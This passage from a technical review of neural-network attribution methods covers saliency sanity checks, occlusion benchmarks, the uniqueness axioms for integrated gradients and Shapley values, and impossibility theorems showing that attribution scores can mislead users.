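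A separate experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already pointed to this problem. When the researchers used IG or guided backpropagation to choose which pixels to remove, accuracy on small photographs held up until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM did much better than these two, and slightly better than the researchers' own method. They suspected that Grad-CAM's smooth maps gave it this slight lead. When they smoothed their own method's maps, it performed about as well as Grad-CAM.

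### Changing the task

The result of a randomisation test can also depend on the images. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a trained network and an untrained one may both respond to it. A correct method could then produce similar maps for both networks. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, described the task as a confounder, because it determines both what the network learns and which images the researchers explain.

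They designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from that of an untrained network. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell which pictures were incomplete. In another, a picture might contain a rectangle or a circle as well as a digit, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to identify the added shape. They also placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a particular group of classes. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the espresso for the trained network, but their maps covered both photographs for networks that had not learned the task.

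Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the randomisation test gave no reason to prefer the gradient. Their experiments do show that guided backpropagation can respond to training. But Nie and colleagues had found that guided backpropagation depends on the lower layers, and the networks Yona and Greenfeld compared could differ in every layer. Changes in the lower layers may therefore explain the different maps. A test of whether the method responds to the upper layers would have to change only those layers, or keep the same network and compute the map for a different class.

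The type of data also affects the results of randomisation tests. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* compared IG with a version that leaves out the final multiplication by the change in each feature. On a photograph, the structural similarity (SSIM) between maps before and after randomisation was about half as high without this factor. On a language model trained to judge film reviews, the factor made little difference, and with both versions the explanations after randomisation bore almost no resemblance to the originals. The model represents each word by many numbers, and the researchers added up the scores of these numbers to get one score per word. They suggested that the patterns contributed by the input largely cancelled in the sum.

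The outline that made IG's result ambiguous on photographs therefore does not appear in all of its explanations. How researchers draw the random weights could also matter. The paper notes that another of its measures depends on this choice, but its experiments used only one scheme.

### Guided backpropagation wins an occlusion test

The clearest conflict came from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), who ran randomization and occlusion tests on the same methods in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They used three standard networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For the occlusion test, they replaced the 30 highest-scored regions of each image one by one with patches from a blurred copy, which removes texture but roughly preserves colour. They tracked how far the network's output fell.

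Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) found regions that mattered much more than those chosen by the plain gradient, gradient times input or IG, but the gradient-based methods did better in the randomisation test. Most of the team had helped invent LRP and so had an interest in the outcome, but their explanation for the conflict rests partly on theorems that anyone can check.

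One theorem concerns SSIM, the similarity measure used in many randomisation tests. It multiplies two factors for each pair of corresponding patches $A$ and $B$ in two maps. One factor compares the mean scores of the patches, and the other compares their patterns:

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B) + c}{\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) + c}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Cov}$ is the covariance between the patches, $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the scores within a patch, and $c$ is a constant. If the means and variances are fixed and the covariance cannot be negative, the similarity is lowest when the covariance is zero. Two maps of independent random noise have zero covariance on average, so a method that ignored the network and returned new random numbers each time would get the best possible score. Binder and colleagues proved similar results for rank correlation and for the squared difference between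 maps.

Noise can make a method appear more sensitive to the randomisation even if its maps contain some information. Suppose two maps contain the same pattern, with variance 1. Ignoring the constant, the factor in the formula is 1. Adding independent noise of variance 1 to each map leaves the covariance at 1 but raises both variances to 2, so the factor falls to $2/4 = 1/2$. With noise of variance 9, it falls to $2/20 = 1/10$. The method then appears ten times as sensitive to the randomisation, although the shared pattern has not changed.

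Gradients in deep ReLU networks look much like noise, which gives them an advantage on these measures. The plain gradient still has meaning as an exact derivative, and it may vary sharply from pixel to pixel because the network's function does. The theorem shows that a low similarity score is not enough to distinguish this variation from noise unrelated to the network.

### What survives when the upper layers are random

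Randomising the upper layers also changes the network less than one might expect. The lower layers still decide which parts of the image produce strong responses, and strong responses tend to remain important whatever weights come after them. Binder and colleagues considered two groups of inputs to a unit with random weights, where every input in the strong group is at least $K$ times as large as any in the weak group. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group contributes at least as much is no more than

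$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right),$$

where $n_L$ and $n_S$ are the numbers of strong and weak inputs. For groups of equal size and $K = 10$, this is about 3%. A part of the image with very strong responses is therefore likely to affect the output both before and after randomisation, and a faithful map may highlight it both times.

Many networks also have *skip connections*, which add a layer's input directly to its output. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer in one such network, the network's scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes still correlated with the original scores, and the part of the LRP explanation that passed through the skip connection hardly changed. It was reasonable for the explanation to stay similar, because the network was still computing something similar.

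These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change, but it is still a flaw that guided backpropagation's maps depend little on the chosen class. An occlusion test that uses explanations of only one class per image cannot reveal this flaw. If a photograph contains one main object, blurring that object will lower the predicted class's score, so a method can do well on the test by outlining the object regardless of the class being explained.

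Binder and colleagues did not dispute that explanations should depend on the weights, but they recommended using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test of whether a map responds at all. In the version of their paper presented at a computer-vision conference in 2023, they also warned against relying on any single test.

### Repairing the randomisation test

Two members of that team later helped develop alternatives, first presented at a workshop in 2023. In the full paper, *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to remove the advantage of noise by averaging each method's maps over 50 slightly altered copies of an image before comparing them. After averaging, the gradient-based methods appeared less sensitive to the weights, while the results for guided backpropagation and the positive version of LRP hardly changed. But the largest difference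 in similarity between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The noise that this averaging removes therefore accounts for only a small part of the difference.

Hedström and colleagues also randomised the layers from the bottom up, so that strong responses from trained lower layers could not persist. In this order, guided backpropagation and positive LRP responded much more to the randomisation than before. This order avoids the problem Binder and colleagues had identified, but because it randomises the lower layers first, it cannot reveal that guided backpropagation largely ignores the upper ones.

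Their other new test does not compare the two maps directly. It sorts the scores in a map into 100 bins and computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins. The result is the relative increase in entropy after all the weights have been randomised:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $e$ is the original map and $\hat{e}$ the map of the randomised network. Hedström and colleagues reasoned that a random network's output is more uncertain, so a faithful explanation of it should be more disordered. On this measure guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient, the reverse of the 2018 result. No method came out best on every task.

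The entropy depends only on the scores' values, not their positions. If randomisation moved every score to a different pixel, the map could change completely and the result would still be zero. A method whose original map already looks disordered also has less room to improve. The new ranking is therefore no stronger evidence for guided backpropagation than the old similarity scores were for the gradient. In some settings, LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked below a control that assigned random scores.

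Hedström and colleagues compared the tests by measuring whether small disturbances to an image or a network left the results unchanged and large ones changed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 across their settings, and the entropy version between 0.55 and 0.74. The improvements were often no larger than the variation between runs. Every method's attributions changed at least somewhat when the weights were random, so all the methods passed by the yes-or-no standard.

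### Occlusion scores that disagree with themselves

Occlusion tests have similar problems. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues borrowed methods that psychologists use to check whether questionnaires give consistent results. They pointed out that a test must be consistent to be a good measure of anything, though consistency doesn't guarantee that it measures the right thing.

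Researchers trained one network on small colour photographs and compared four attribution methods and an edge detector. When they removed the highest-scored pixels first, gradient times input did best if they replaced the pixels with the average colour, and SHAP did best if they used random colours. They then removed the lowest-scored pixels first, which should reduce the network's performance as little as possible. On this test of faithfulness to the network, the edge detector did best, although it had no access to the network, and gradient times input did worst. Edge detectors give low scores to large areas of even colour, and replacing such areas with an average colour removes little that a network needs.

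The rankings also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured the agreement with a statistic that equals 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. The average over 10,000 images may therefore be a poor guide to which method to trust for the next image. Tomsett and colleagues also tried a metric that alters one pixel at a time. Its correlation with the scores from removing the most important pixels first ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the method. The study covers only one network, and they present it as an illustration of what can go wrong.

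### Networks with known faults

Researchers can also build test cases in which they know what a map should show. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly, Liccardi and Kim introduced faults into image classifiers and checked whether attribution methods could expose them. In one test, they gave birds and dogs different types of background, then trained a network to tell the animals apart. In others, they mislabelled training images or replaced some of a trained network's weights.

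The methods could reveal that a network relied on the background, but they could not reliably identify mislabelled examples. Methods with modified backpropagation failed to detect damage to the upper layers, which agrees with the 2018 results. When the team asked people to decide whether a classifier was fit for use, the participants relied mostly on its predictions and made little use of the maps. Even a method that exposes a fault in principle may therefore not help someone find it.

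The benchmark XAI-Units, released in 2025, uses much simpler models, built so that their mechanisms are known. It uses synthetic data to test one behaviour at a time, such as interactions between features, effects that cancel out, and sudden jumps in the output. Its developers compare this to unit testing in software, where programmers check each small part of a program separately. These tests avoid doubt about whether a failure comes from the network or the attribution method.

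Benchmark developers sometimes have to choose which scores count as correct, even when they know the mechanism. For the product $x_1x_2$ from the first section, they could require one half for each feature or 1 for each, and the axioms of fair division are one way to choose. Almost everyone agrees, however, that a feature the function ignores should get zero.

Results on simple models may also fail to generalize. Tomsett and colleagues tried to generate correct maps from puzzles used to test human visual reasoning. They succeeded only for very simple models, and the results did not predict what they found on more complex ones.

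### Rejecting a method without ranking the rest

In *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* (2020), Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos argued that researchers relied too heavily on intuition, and used saliency maps as one of their main examples. They wanted researchers to state hypotheses that experiments could prove wrong, and then try to disprove them. Tomsett and colleagues similarly argued that axioms cannot establish whether a method gives high scores to the features that matter in a given network. They noted that giving every pixel the same score can satisfy several proposed axioms, including implementation invariance. That method would violate the dummy axiom, so it is not a counterexample to the full list of axioms behind integrated gradients, but it shows that a method can satisfy several plausible axioms and still be useless.

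The history of guided backpropagation supports the demand for tests, since people had adopted the method because its pictures looked good. It also shows that a demand for tests is not enough. Depending on the experiment, a researcher could have reached almost any conclusion about whether it was better than the plain gradient:

| Experiment | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
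| Randomise weights from the top, 2018 | Passes | Fails |
| Remove pixels and retrain | No better than random | No better than random |
| Compare networks on specially designed tasks | Passes | Passes |
| Replace top-scored regions with blurred patches | Worse | Better |
| Measure the rise in entropy after randomisation | Worse | Better |

Researchers can also design a method to pass a test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified gradient times input and LRP by making the classes compete for each pixel, which removed some pixels from the map. Both methods then passed the randomisation tests. The change may have improved the maps, since it uses information about all the classes, but passing the tests does not show that it did. The researchers called for checks that disrupt the network less.

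Most of the contradictions in the table disappear if each experiment is tied to a specific claim. The occlusion results of Binder and colleagues support the claim that a guided backpropagation map marks regions whose blurring lowers the score of the predicted class, for the networks they tested. But the method's insensitivity to the choice of class is enough to reject the claim that the map explains why the network chose one class over another, however well the method scores on occlusion tests. The plain gradient passes the class-sensitivity test, but it isn't necessarily the best way to find the regions that matter most.

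## What the axioms guarantee and what they do not, 2019 to 2026

Sundararajan and colleagues argued in 2017 that only path methods satisfy their axioms, and that integrated gradients (IG) is the only path method that treats interchangeable features equally. Both claims were false as stated, and between 2021 and 2025 mathematicians found the errors and repaired the argument by adding axioms. Over the same years, other researchers proved that scores can satisfy the axioms and still not help answer many practical questions about a model.

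### Paths that double back

The first claim relied on Friedman's theorem about sharing costs, which assumes that the cost never falls as demand rises and that nobody's share is negative. Neural networks can violate the first assumption, because a brighter pixel can lower a class score. When the score falls, completeness forces at least one attribution to be negative, which violates the second. Friedman's theorem also assumes that the cost function has continuous derivatives, which ReLU networks generally lack.

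Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the claim fails without these assumptions. Their counterexample is a path that doubles back. For example, with $F = x_1x_2$, a path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ could go once anticlockwise around the unit square, then along its bottom and up its right side. The first feature's score doesn't change along the bottom, where $x_2 = 0$, and falls by 1 on the way back along the top. The second feature's score rises by 1 on each of the two trips up the right side, so the final scores are $-1$ and 2.

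Like every path method, this one satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. But its scores could not come from averaging monotone paths, on which each feature only moves towards its final value, because those paths give no negative scores for a function that never falls. In cost sharing, the ban on negative shares had excluded this division.

Non-monotone paths can arise in reasonable methods. To credit the units inside a network, researchers can follow each unit's output while the input moves along the straight line, and that output may rise and then fall. The 2022 paper left open whether every method that satisfies the original axioms is an average over paths, monotone or not.

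The repair is an axiom called *non-decreasing positivity*. If the output never falls while features move from their baseline values towards their input values, no feature may get a negative score. For functions with continuous derivatives, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. The proof adds to $F$ a linear function steep enough that the sum never falls. The new axiom makes the sum's scores nonnegative, so Friedman's theorem applies to the sum, and by linearity the linear function's scores can then be subtracted. The result extends to ReLU networks if the paths don't run along kinks.

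*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) had already reduced attribution to cost sharing in the same way, but without the new axiom. Its axioms therefore did not guarantee that a method would give nonnegative scores for the non-decreasing functions.

### Curves that respect symmetry

The second claim fails because symmetry preservation applies only when two interchangeable features start at the same value and end at the same value. As Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed out, a method can follow the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a compact example:

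$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\,t^{(x_i - x'_i)^2}.$$

From $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ the path is a straight line, and each feature gets half of the change in $x_1x_2$. From $(0,0)$ to $(1, \tfrac12)$ the path is $(t, \tfrac12 t^{1/4})$, so the second feature approaches its final value sooner than the first. The output rises by 0.5, and this path attributes 0.4 to the first feature and 0.1 to the second, while IG attributes 0.25 to each. Lerma and Lucas called their counterexample artificial and saw no reason to abandon straight lines because of it.

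Researchers have also proposed other paths for practical reasons. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the network to reduce noise in the map. The paper proves that interchangeable features get equal scores if their values are equal at every point of the path. But because the path depends on the network, the scores for a sum of two networks need not equal the sum of the scores for each network, so the method does not satisfy linearity.

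Lerma and Lucas also found a gap in the proof of completeness. The 2017 proof assumed only that the function is continuous and has a derivative almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase function meets both conditions and rises from 0 to 1, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so its gradient integrates to 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas closed the gap by requiring the function to be *Lipschitz continuous* and to have a derivative at almost every point of the path. The output of a Lipschitz continuous function never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. ReLU networks are always Lipschitz continuous, but they can lack a derivative along an entire path. For example, $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has no derivative on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, so IG is undefined there.

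Software still returns numbers there, because the common libraries set the derivative of a ReLU to 0 when its input is 0. IG as programmed therefore violates implementation invariance at this tie, since a network that computes the maximum as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$ gets the scores $(0, 1)$ and one that computes it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + x_1$ gets $(1, 0)$.

### Four sets of axioms that single out IG

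In 2025 Lundstrom and Razaviyayn published four sets of conditions that only IG satisfies.

| Conditions | The condition that does most of the work |
|---|---|
| A single monotone path, symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance | Changing a feature's units must not change the scores |
| Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, scores are proportional to feature values |
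| Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | A feature to which the output is everywhere more sensitive gets a higher score per unit of change |
| A fixed split for products of powers, continuity | For $x_1^{100}x_2$, the features share the credit in the ratio 100 to 1 |

The first set of axioms repairs the 2017 argument. Affine scale invariance forces a path method to use the same shape of path between every pair of points, apart from stretching. Symmetry requires the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ to be the diagonal, and a stretched diagonal is still straight, so the path between any two points must be a straight line. The curve in the example above violates affine scale invariance, because measuring the second feature in units half as large turns $(1, \tfrac12)$ into $(1, 1)$ and changes the split from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.25 each.

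Proportionality requires that when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, attributions are proportional to the feature values. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate it with $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at the input $(5, 1)$, where the output is 216. IG attributes 180 to the first feature and 36 to the second, while Shapley-Shubik attributes 170 and 46. Symmetric monotonicity also requires equal attribution per unit here, because the output is equally sensitive to both features everywhere. IG gives both features 36 per unit, but Shapley-Shubik gives 34 to the first and 46 to the second.

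The third set of axioms covers ReLU networks if it also includes non-decreasing positivity, or if its monotonicity condition compares small finite changes instead of derivatives. The proof for the fourth set covers only *analytic* functions, which have no kinks and can be approximated by a Taylor series. This set's continuity condition requires the scores for the Taylor approximations to approach those for the function itself. To connect this result with real networks, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replaced every ReLU with a smooth approximation and proved that the IG scores converge to those of the ReLU network as the approximation improves, unless the line from the baseline to the input runs along a kink.

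These theorems are sound, but each assumes a condition that already favours the diagonal, so a reader who doubts the condition has no reason to accept the conclusion. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more sensible for investments than for models. They doubt that a single best method exists and suggest treating the extra axioms as describing when IG is preferable.

### Many Shapley values

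The discrete Shapley value had a uniqueness theorem from the start, but the theorem assumes the game is already defined. To apply it to a model, someone has to decide what the model outputs when a feature is absent, and Sundararajan and Najmi showed how much the attributions depend on that choice.

Suppose two features in a data set are always equal, both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half, and the input to explain is $(1, 1)$. The table gives the Shapley values under four definitions of an "absent" feature, for a model that multiplies the two features and for one that uses only the first.

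| Treatment of absent features | $f = x_1x_2$ | $f = x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Set them to a baseline of 0 | $(1/2, 1/2)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| Copy them together from a random example | $(1/4, 1/4)$ | $(1/2, 0)$ |
| Draw each one separately from its own column | $(3/8, 3/8)$ | $(1/2, 0)$ |
| Average the output over examples that match the known features | $(1/4, 1/4)$ | $(1/4, 1/4)$ |

Every row is a correct Shapley value for its own game. The last row uses the conditional expectation from the original definition of SHAP, and it gives credit to the second feature even though the model doesn't use it. This happens because $x_2 = 1$ implies $x_1 = 1$ in the data, so conditioning on $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected output. The attribution therefore satisfies the dummy axiom for the game but not for the model.

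Sundararajan and Najmi found the same thing when they fitted a linear model to the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional Shapley values gave nonzero scores to the other seven too. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data, so that no two patients share a value, makes all ten scores identical. Any single feature then identifies the patient, so whichever feature comes first in the order gets all the credit, and each feature comes first equally often.

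The conditional version measures how much knowing a feature would help someone predict the output. An auditor might want to know this when checking whether a lender's decisions are associated with the applicant's sex. But if the auditor asks whether the model uses sex as an input, a score like the ones above would wrongly indicate that it does.

For IG and the first row of the table, the choice is in the baseline, where a reader can at least see it. Sundararajan and Najmi find this flexibility useful. For a refused loan applicant, they suggest a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that the explanation covers only things the applicant can change. Where no baseline stands out, they propose averaging over several. Sarpong and Commey think such choices cause many disagreements between methods, and they offer a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices.

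The uniqueness proof for SHAP also contained an error. Lundberg and Lee had dropped symmetry from the axioms because they thought the others implied it. Sundararajan and Najmi gave as a counterexample a method that always adds the features in one fixed order and credits each with the change it causes. For $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, it gives the last feature 1 and the others 0, although the three features are interchangeable. The method meets all three of Lundberg and Lee's conditions, so the theorem needs symmetry as a separate axiom.

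A faster version of SHAP for deep networks violates implementation invariance, as DeepLIFT does, because it applies Shapley values layer by layer. If a network multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ and then the result by $x_3$, the scores for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, the scores are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, even though the function is the same.

### Which axioms make a map depend on the weights

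A method can satisfy completeness and still fail a randomisation test. Completeness requires the scores to add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. That total changes when the model's weights change, but a method can match the new total by rescaling a fixed map.

An attribution rule can divide the change in the model's output equally among all features that differ from the baseline. This rule satisfies completeness, Sensitivity(a), implementation invariance, linearity, symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity. With a black baseline, its map is a flat silhouette of everything in the photograph that isn't black. Randomizing the model's weights changes only the silhouette's brightness and sign, which the usual software removes before drawing the map. Apart from the stronger conditions that single out IG, Dummy is the only axiom discussed here that rules out this method for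 explaining arbitrary functions.

The positive rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does something similar in real networks, where its map converges to a fixed pattern multiplied by the class score. A network with one hidden layer, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, is enough to show this. At $(1,1)$ the score $h_1 - h_2$ is $-1$ and the score $2h_1 - 5h_2$ is $-8$. Positive LRP passes all the relevance through $h_1$, the only unit with a positive weight, and returns $(-1, 0)$ and $(-8, 0)$. Each map sums to its score, but the two maps are identical after rescaling. IG with a baseline of zero returns $(0, -1)$ and $(-3, -5)$, which are not proportional.

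Linearity comes closer to guaranteeing a response. The last layer of a classifier usually computes a weighted sum $F = \sum_k v_k h_k$ of the units below it. For any method $A$ that satisfies linearity,

$$A(F) = \sum_k v_k\,A(h_k).$$

Randomising the output weights $v_k$ therefore produces a random mixture of the units' maps. Unless those maps are all multiples of one another, the mixture almost always changes in more than scale. The silhouette rule satisfies linearity, but it assigns every unit the same silhouette, so only the scale changes. Dummy and completeness prevent this whenever the units respond to different features, because all the credit for a unit that depends only on $x_1$, for example, must go to $x_1$.

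Linearity separates the methods in the 2018 tests better than completeness does. The plain gradient violates completeness but is linear, because the derivative of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the derivatives, so its map responds to the output weights. IG, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, and Grad-CAM before its final ReLU are also linear, so their maps respond to these weights too. Guided backpropagation breaks linearity when it discards negative signals. Its maps for $h_1$ and $h_2$ are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, so linearity would require $(0, -1)$ for $h_1 - h_2$, but it returns $(1, 0)$.

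*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* shows that if a method satisfies linearity and dummy, a feature's score depends on the model only through the derivative with respect to that feature. If two functions have the same derivative with respect to a feature everywhere, their difference doesn't depend on that feature. Dummy makes the feature's score for the difference zero, and linearity then makes its scores for the two functions equal. A backward rule whose scores can't be computed from the exact derivatives must therefore violate at least one of the two axioms.

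None of this guarantees that a method will pass. The argument about mixtures covers only the output layer, since the weights below it act through ReLUs. It also concerns signed scores, while several of the 2018 measures ignored signs. Satisfying the axioms can even make a method do worse on those measures. For a linear model $\sum_i w_ix_i$, linearity, dummy and completeness together allow only one attribution, $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. With a black baseline, every method that satisfies the three axioms must therefore give zero to black pixels and tend to give larger scores to bright ones. At least in linear models, the axioms produce the outline of the bird that made IG's result ambiguous, and choosing a different path would not remove it.

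### When the scores cannot answer the question

The axioms describe the scores, but people usually compute scores to learn how the model behaves. A refused applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise the chance of a loan, or a hospital whether its X-ray classifier reacts to a watermark. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues studied how well a person could answer such questions from the scores alone. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the work in 2024.

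They treated the problem as a statistical test between two kinds of model. Let $\mathcal{F}_0$ contain the models whose output rises with a feature near the input, and $\mathcal{F}_1$ the models whose output falls. The user sees only the attribution $\Phi(f)$ and decides, with probability $h(\Phi(f))$, that the model belongs to $\mathcal{F}_1$. Two numbers measure the quality of the decision:

$$\mathrm{Spec} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0}\,[1 - h(\Phi(f))], \qquad \mathrm{Sens} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\Phi(f)).$$

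*Specificity* is the lowest probability of being right about a model in $\mathcal{F}_0$, and *sensitivity* is the lowest probability of being right about a model in $\mathcal{F}_1$. A perfect test scores 1 on both. A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a fair coin scores 1/2 on each, and guessing at random with any other odds also gives two scores that add up to 1.

The theorem states that for any method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including IG and SHAP,

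$$\mathrm{Spec} + \mathrm{Sens} \leq 1.$$

Therefore, no way of interpreting the scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. The linearity condition here requires only that, if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function. The result covers the most common form of SHAP, which replaces absent features without regard to the ones present. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the conditional version to need a different proof.

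The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around the input and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. A black image normally meets the baseline condition, as does a training set with a single example far enough away. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this, but linear models can't, and their scores do reveal the behaviour.

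The proof by Bilodeau and colleagues uses a model that depends on only one feature. With a single baseline, completeness makes that feature's score equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, whichever method computes it. The user wants to know how the model behaves near the input, but changing the model near the baseline, which is somewhere else, can give the score any value. Bilodeau and colleagues construct two models with the same score, one rising near the input and one falling there, so no test based only on the score can distinguish them.

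Two functions on the interval from 0 to 1 are enough to show this:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = \min(4x,\; 3 - 2x).$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ both equal 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at the input $x = 1$, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in each. IG, for example, gets 1 for $g$ by averaging a slope of 4 over the first half of the line and $-2$ over the second. But at the input, $f$ has slope $+1$ and $g$ has slope $-2$, so if $x$ is an applicant's income, earning a little more helps under $f$ and hurts under $g$. Even a small network can behave like $g$, since for nonnegative $x$ two ReLU units can compute it as $4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12)$.

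A score of zero can also mislead, because it doesn't show that the output is insensitive to the feature. The function $\max(x, 1 - x)$ equals 1 at both ends of the interval, so the feature gets zero, although the output rises with slope 1 at the input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem doesn't strictly cover that case, because a criterion is either applied or dropped, and the proof needs a feature with more than a few possible values. But a Shapley value averages a criterion's effect over combinations of the other criteria, so effects in opposite directions can still cancel.

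### How often the scores mislead

Because a theorem about the worst model in a class doesn't show how often ordinary models mislead their users, Bilodeau and colleagues also considered a simple random family, $f(x) = ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They concluded that a complete and linear method gives a score with the opposite sign to the slope in at least a quarter of cases, provided the baseline average of $x^n$ is between 1/2 and 1. The preprint's proof omits the baseline average of $x$ itself. The result still holds if that average is zero or negative, but it can fail if it is well above zero. For $n = 2$, the signs disagree about 31% of the time if the baseline is $-0.9$ or $0.9$ with equal probability, but only about 1% of the time if the baseline is always $0.9$.

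The experiments used five tables of data (on wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and the age of abalone) and three sets of small images (MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10). The researchers trained ten networks on each, from different random starting points. The classifiers' average accuracy ranged from 80% to 100%. To see how each network behaved, they then varied one feature at a time in 20 test examples, by up to 10% of its range in either direction. For images, they varied only a sample of ten pixels.

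The researchers asked two questions about each feature. In the recourse task, the user decides whether raising the feature gives a higher average output than lowering it by checking if the score exceeds a threshold. In the spurious-feature task, the user judges from the size of the score whether the output varies more strongly with the feature than in 80% of comparable cases. The researchers tried 40 thresholds for each combination and plotted the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms.

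SHAP and IG performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. For IG, a baseline of zeros generally did worse than a baseline of the lowest feature values, but often neither did well. On some tabular datasets, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than random guessing. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

On tabular data, methods without a distant baseline did better on questions about the model's behaviour near the input, which supports the theory. The image results are weaker evidence against the axioms, because the plain gradient, which does not satisfy completeness, also failed. A gradient is guaranteed to give the right answer only for small enough changes, and 10% of a pixel's range may be too large. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the networks trained on tabular data were closer to linear.

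Their alternative is to skip the scores and query the model. To find out whether the output falls when income rises, a user can raise the income slightly and run the model again. For $g$, moving from 1 to 1.01 lowers the output by 0.02, which settles the matter. For a spurious feature, the user tries random values of the feature and looks for a change in the output. Suppose the output changes at most $L$ times as fast as the input, and the user wants to detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ when the feature rises by up to $\delta$. After $n$ random queries, specificity is 1 and

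$$\mathrm{Sens} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may vary together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate it at roughly 20,000 for a watermark of ten pixels. Direct querying is therefore practical for a question about one or a few features, but not for a search through every combination of pixels.

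### The defence of IG

A defender of IG can accept the theorem and deny that it exposes an error. In the example above, $x$ is the only feature, and moving it from 0 to 1 raised the output of both functions by 1, so a score of 1 correctly measures how much the change in $x$ contributed. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also interpret the scores as each feature's part in the change from the baseline output to the actual one. Economists had drawn the same distinction between Aumann-Shapley prices, which recover the total cost, and marginal-cost prices, which describe costs near the current output.

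The reply is right about what IG computes, but it implies that an explanation is useful only if someone cares about the change from the baseline, and often nobody does. Bilodeau and colleagues cite published work that uses SHAP or IG to choose which features to adjust to make a model's outcomes fairer. That choice depends on how the outcomes would change if those features were adjusted.

The defence is stronger when both ends of the comparison matter. Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, compare a refused loan applicant with a changed version of the same applicant whom the model would accept, and divide the improvement in the score among the changes. In their example, the applicant opens a checking account and clears a poor credit history, and part of the improvement appears only when both happen. The usual Shapley value splits that part equally. Their method breaks each change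 into small steps and applies the Shapley value to the steps, so its results approach those of IG as the steps shrink. On a standard set of German credit records, this changed the ranking of the features in 12.3% of cases. The applicant still cannot conclude that going further in the same direction would help, but IG was built to divide a specific improvement like this one.

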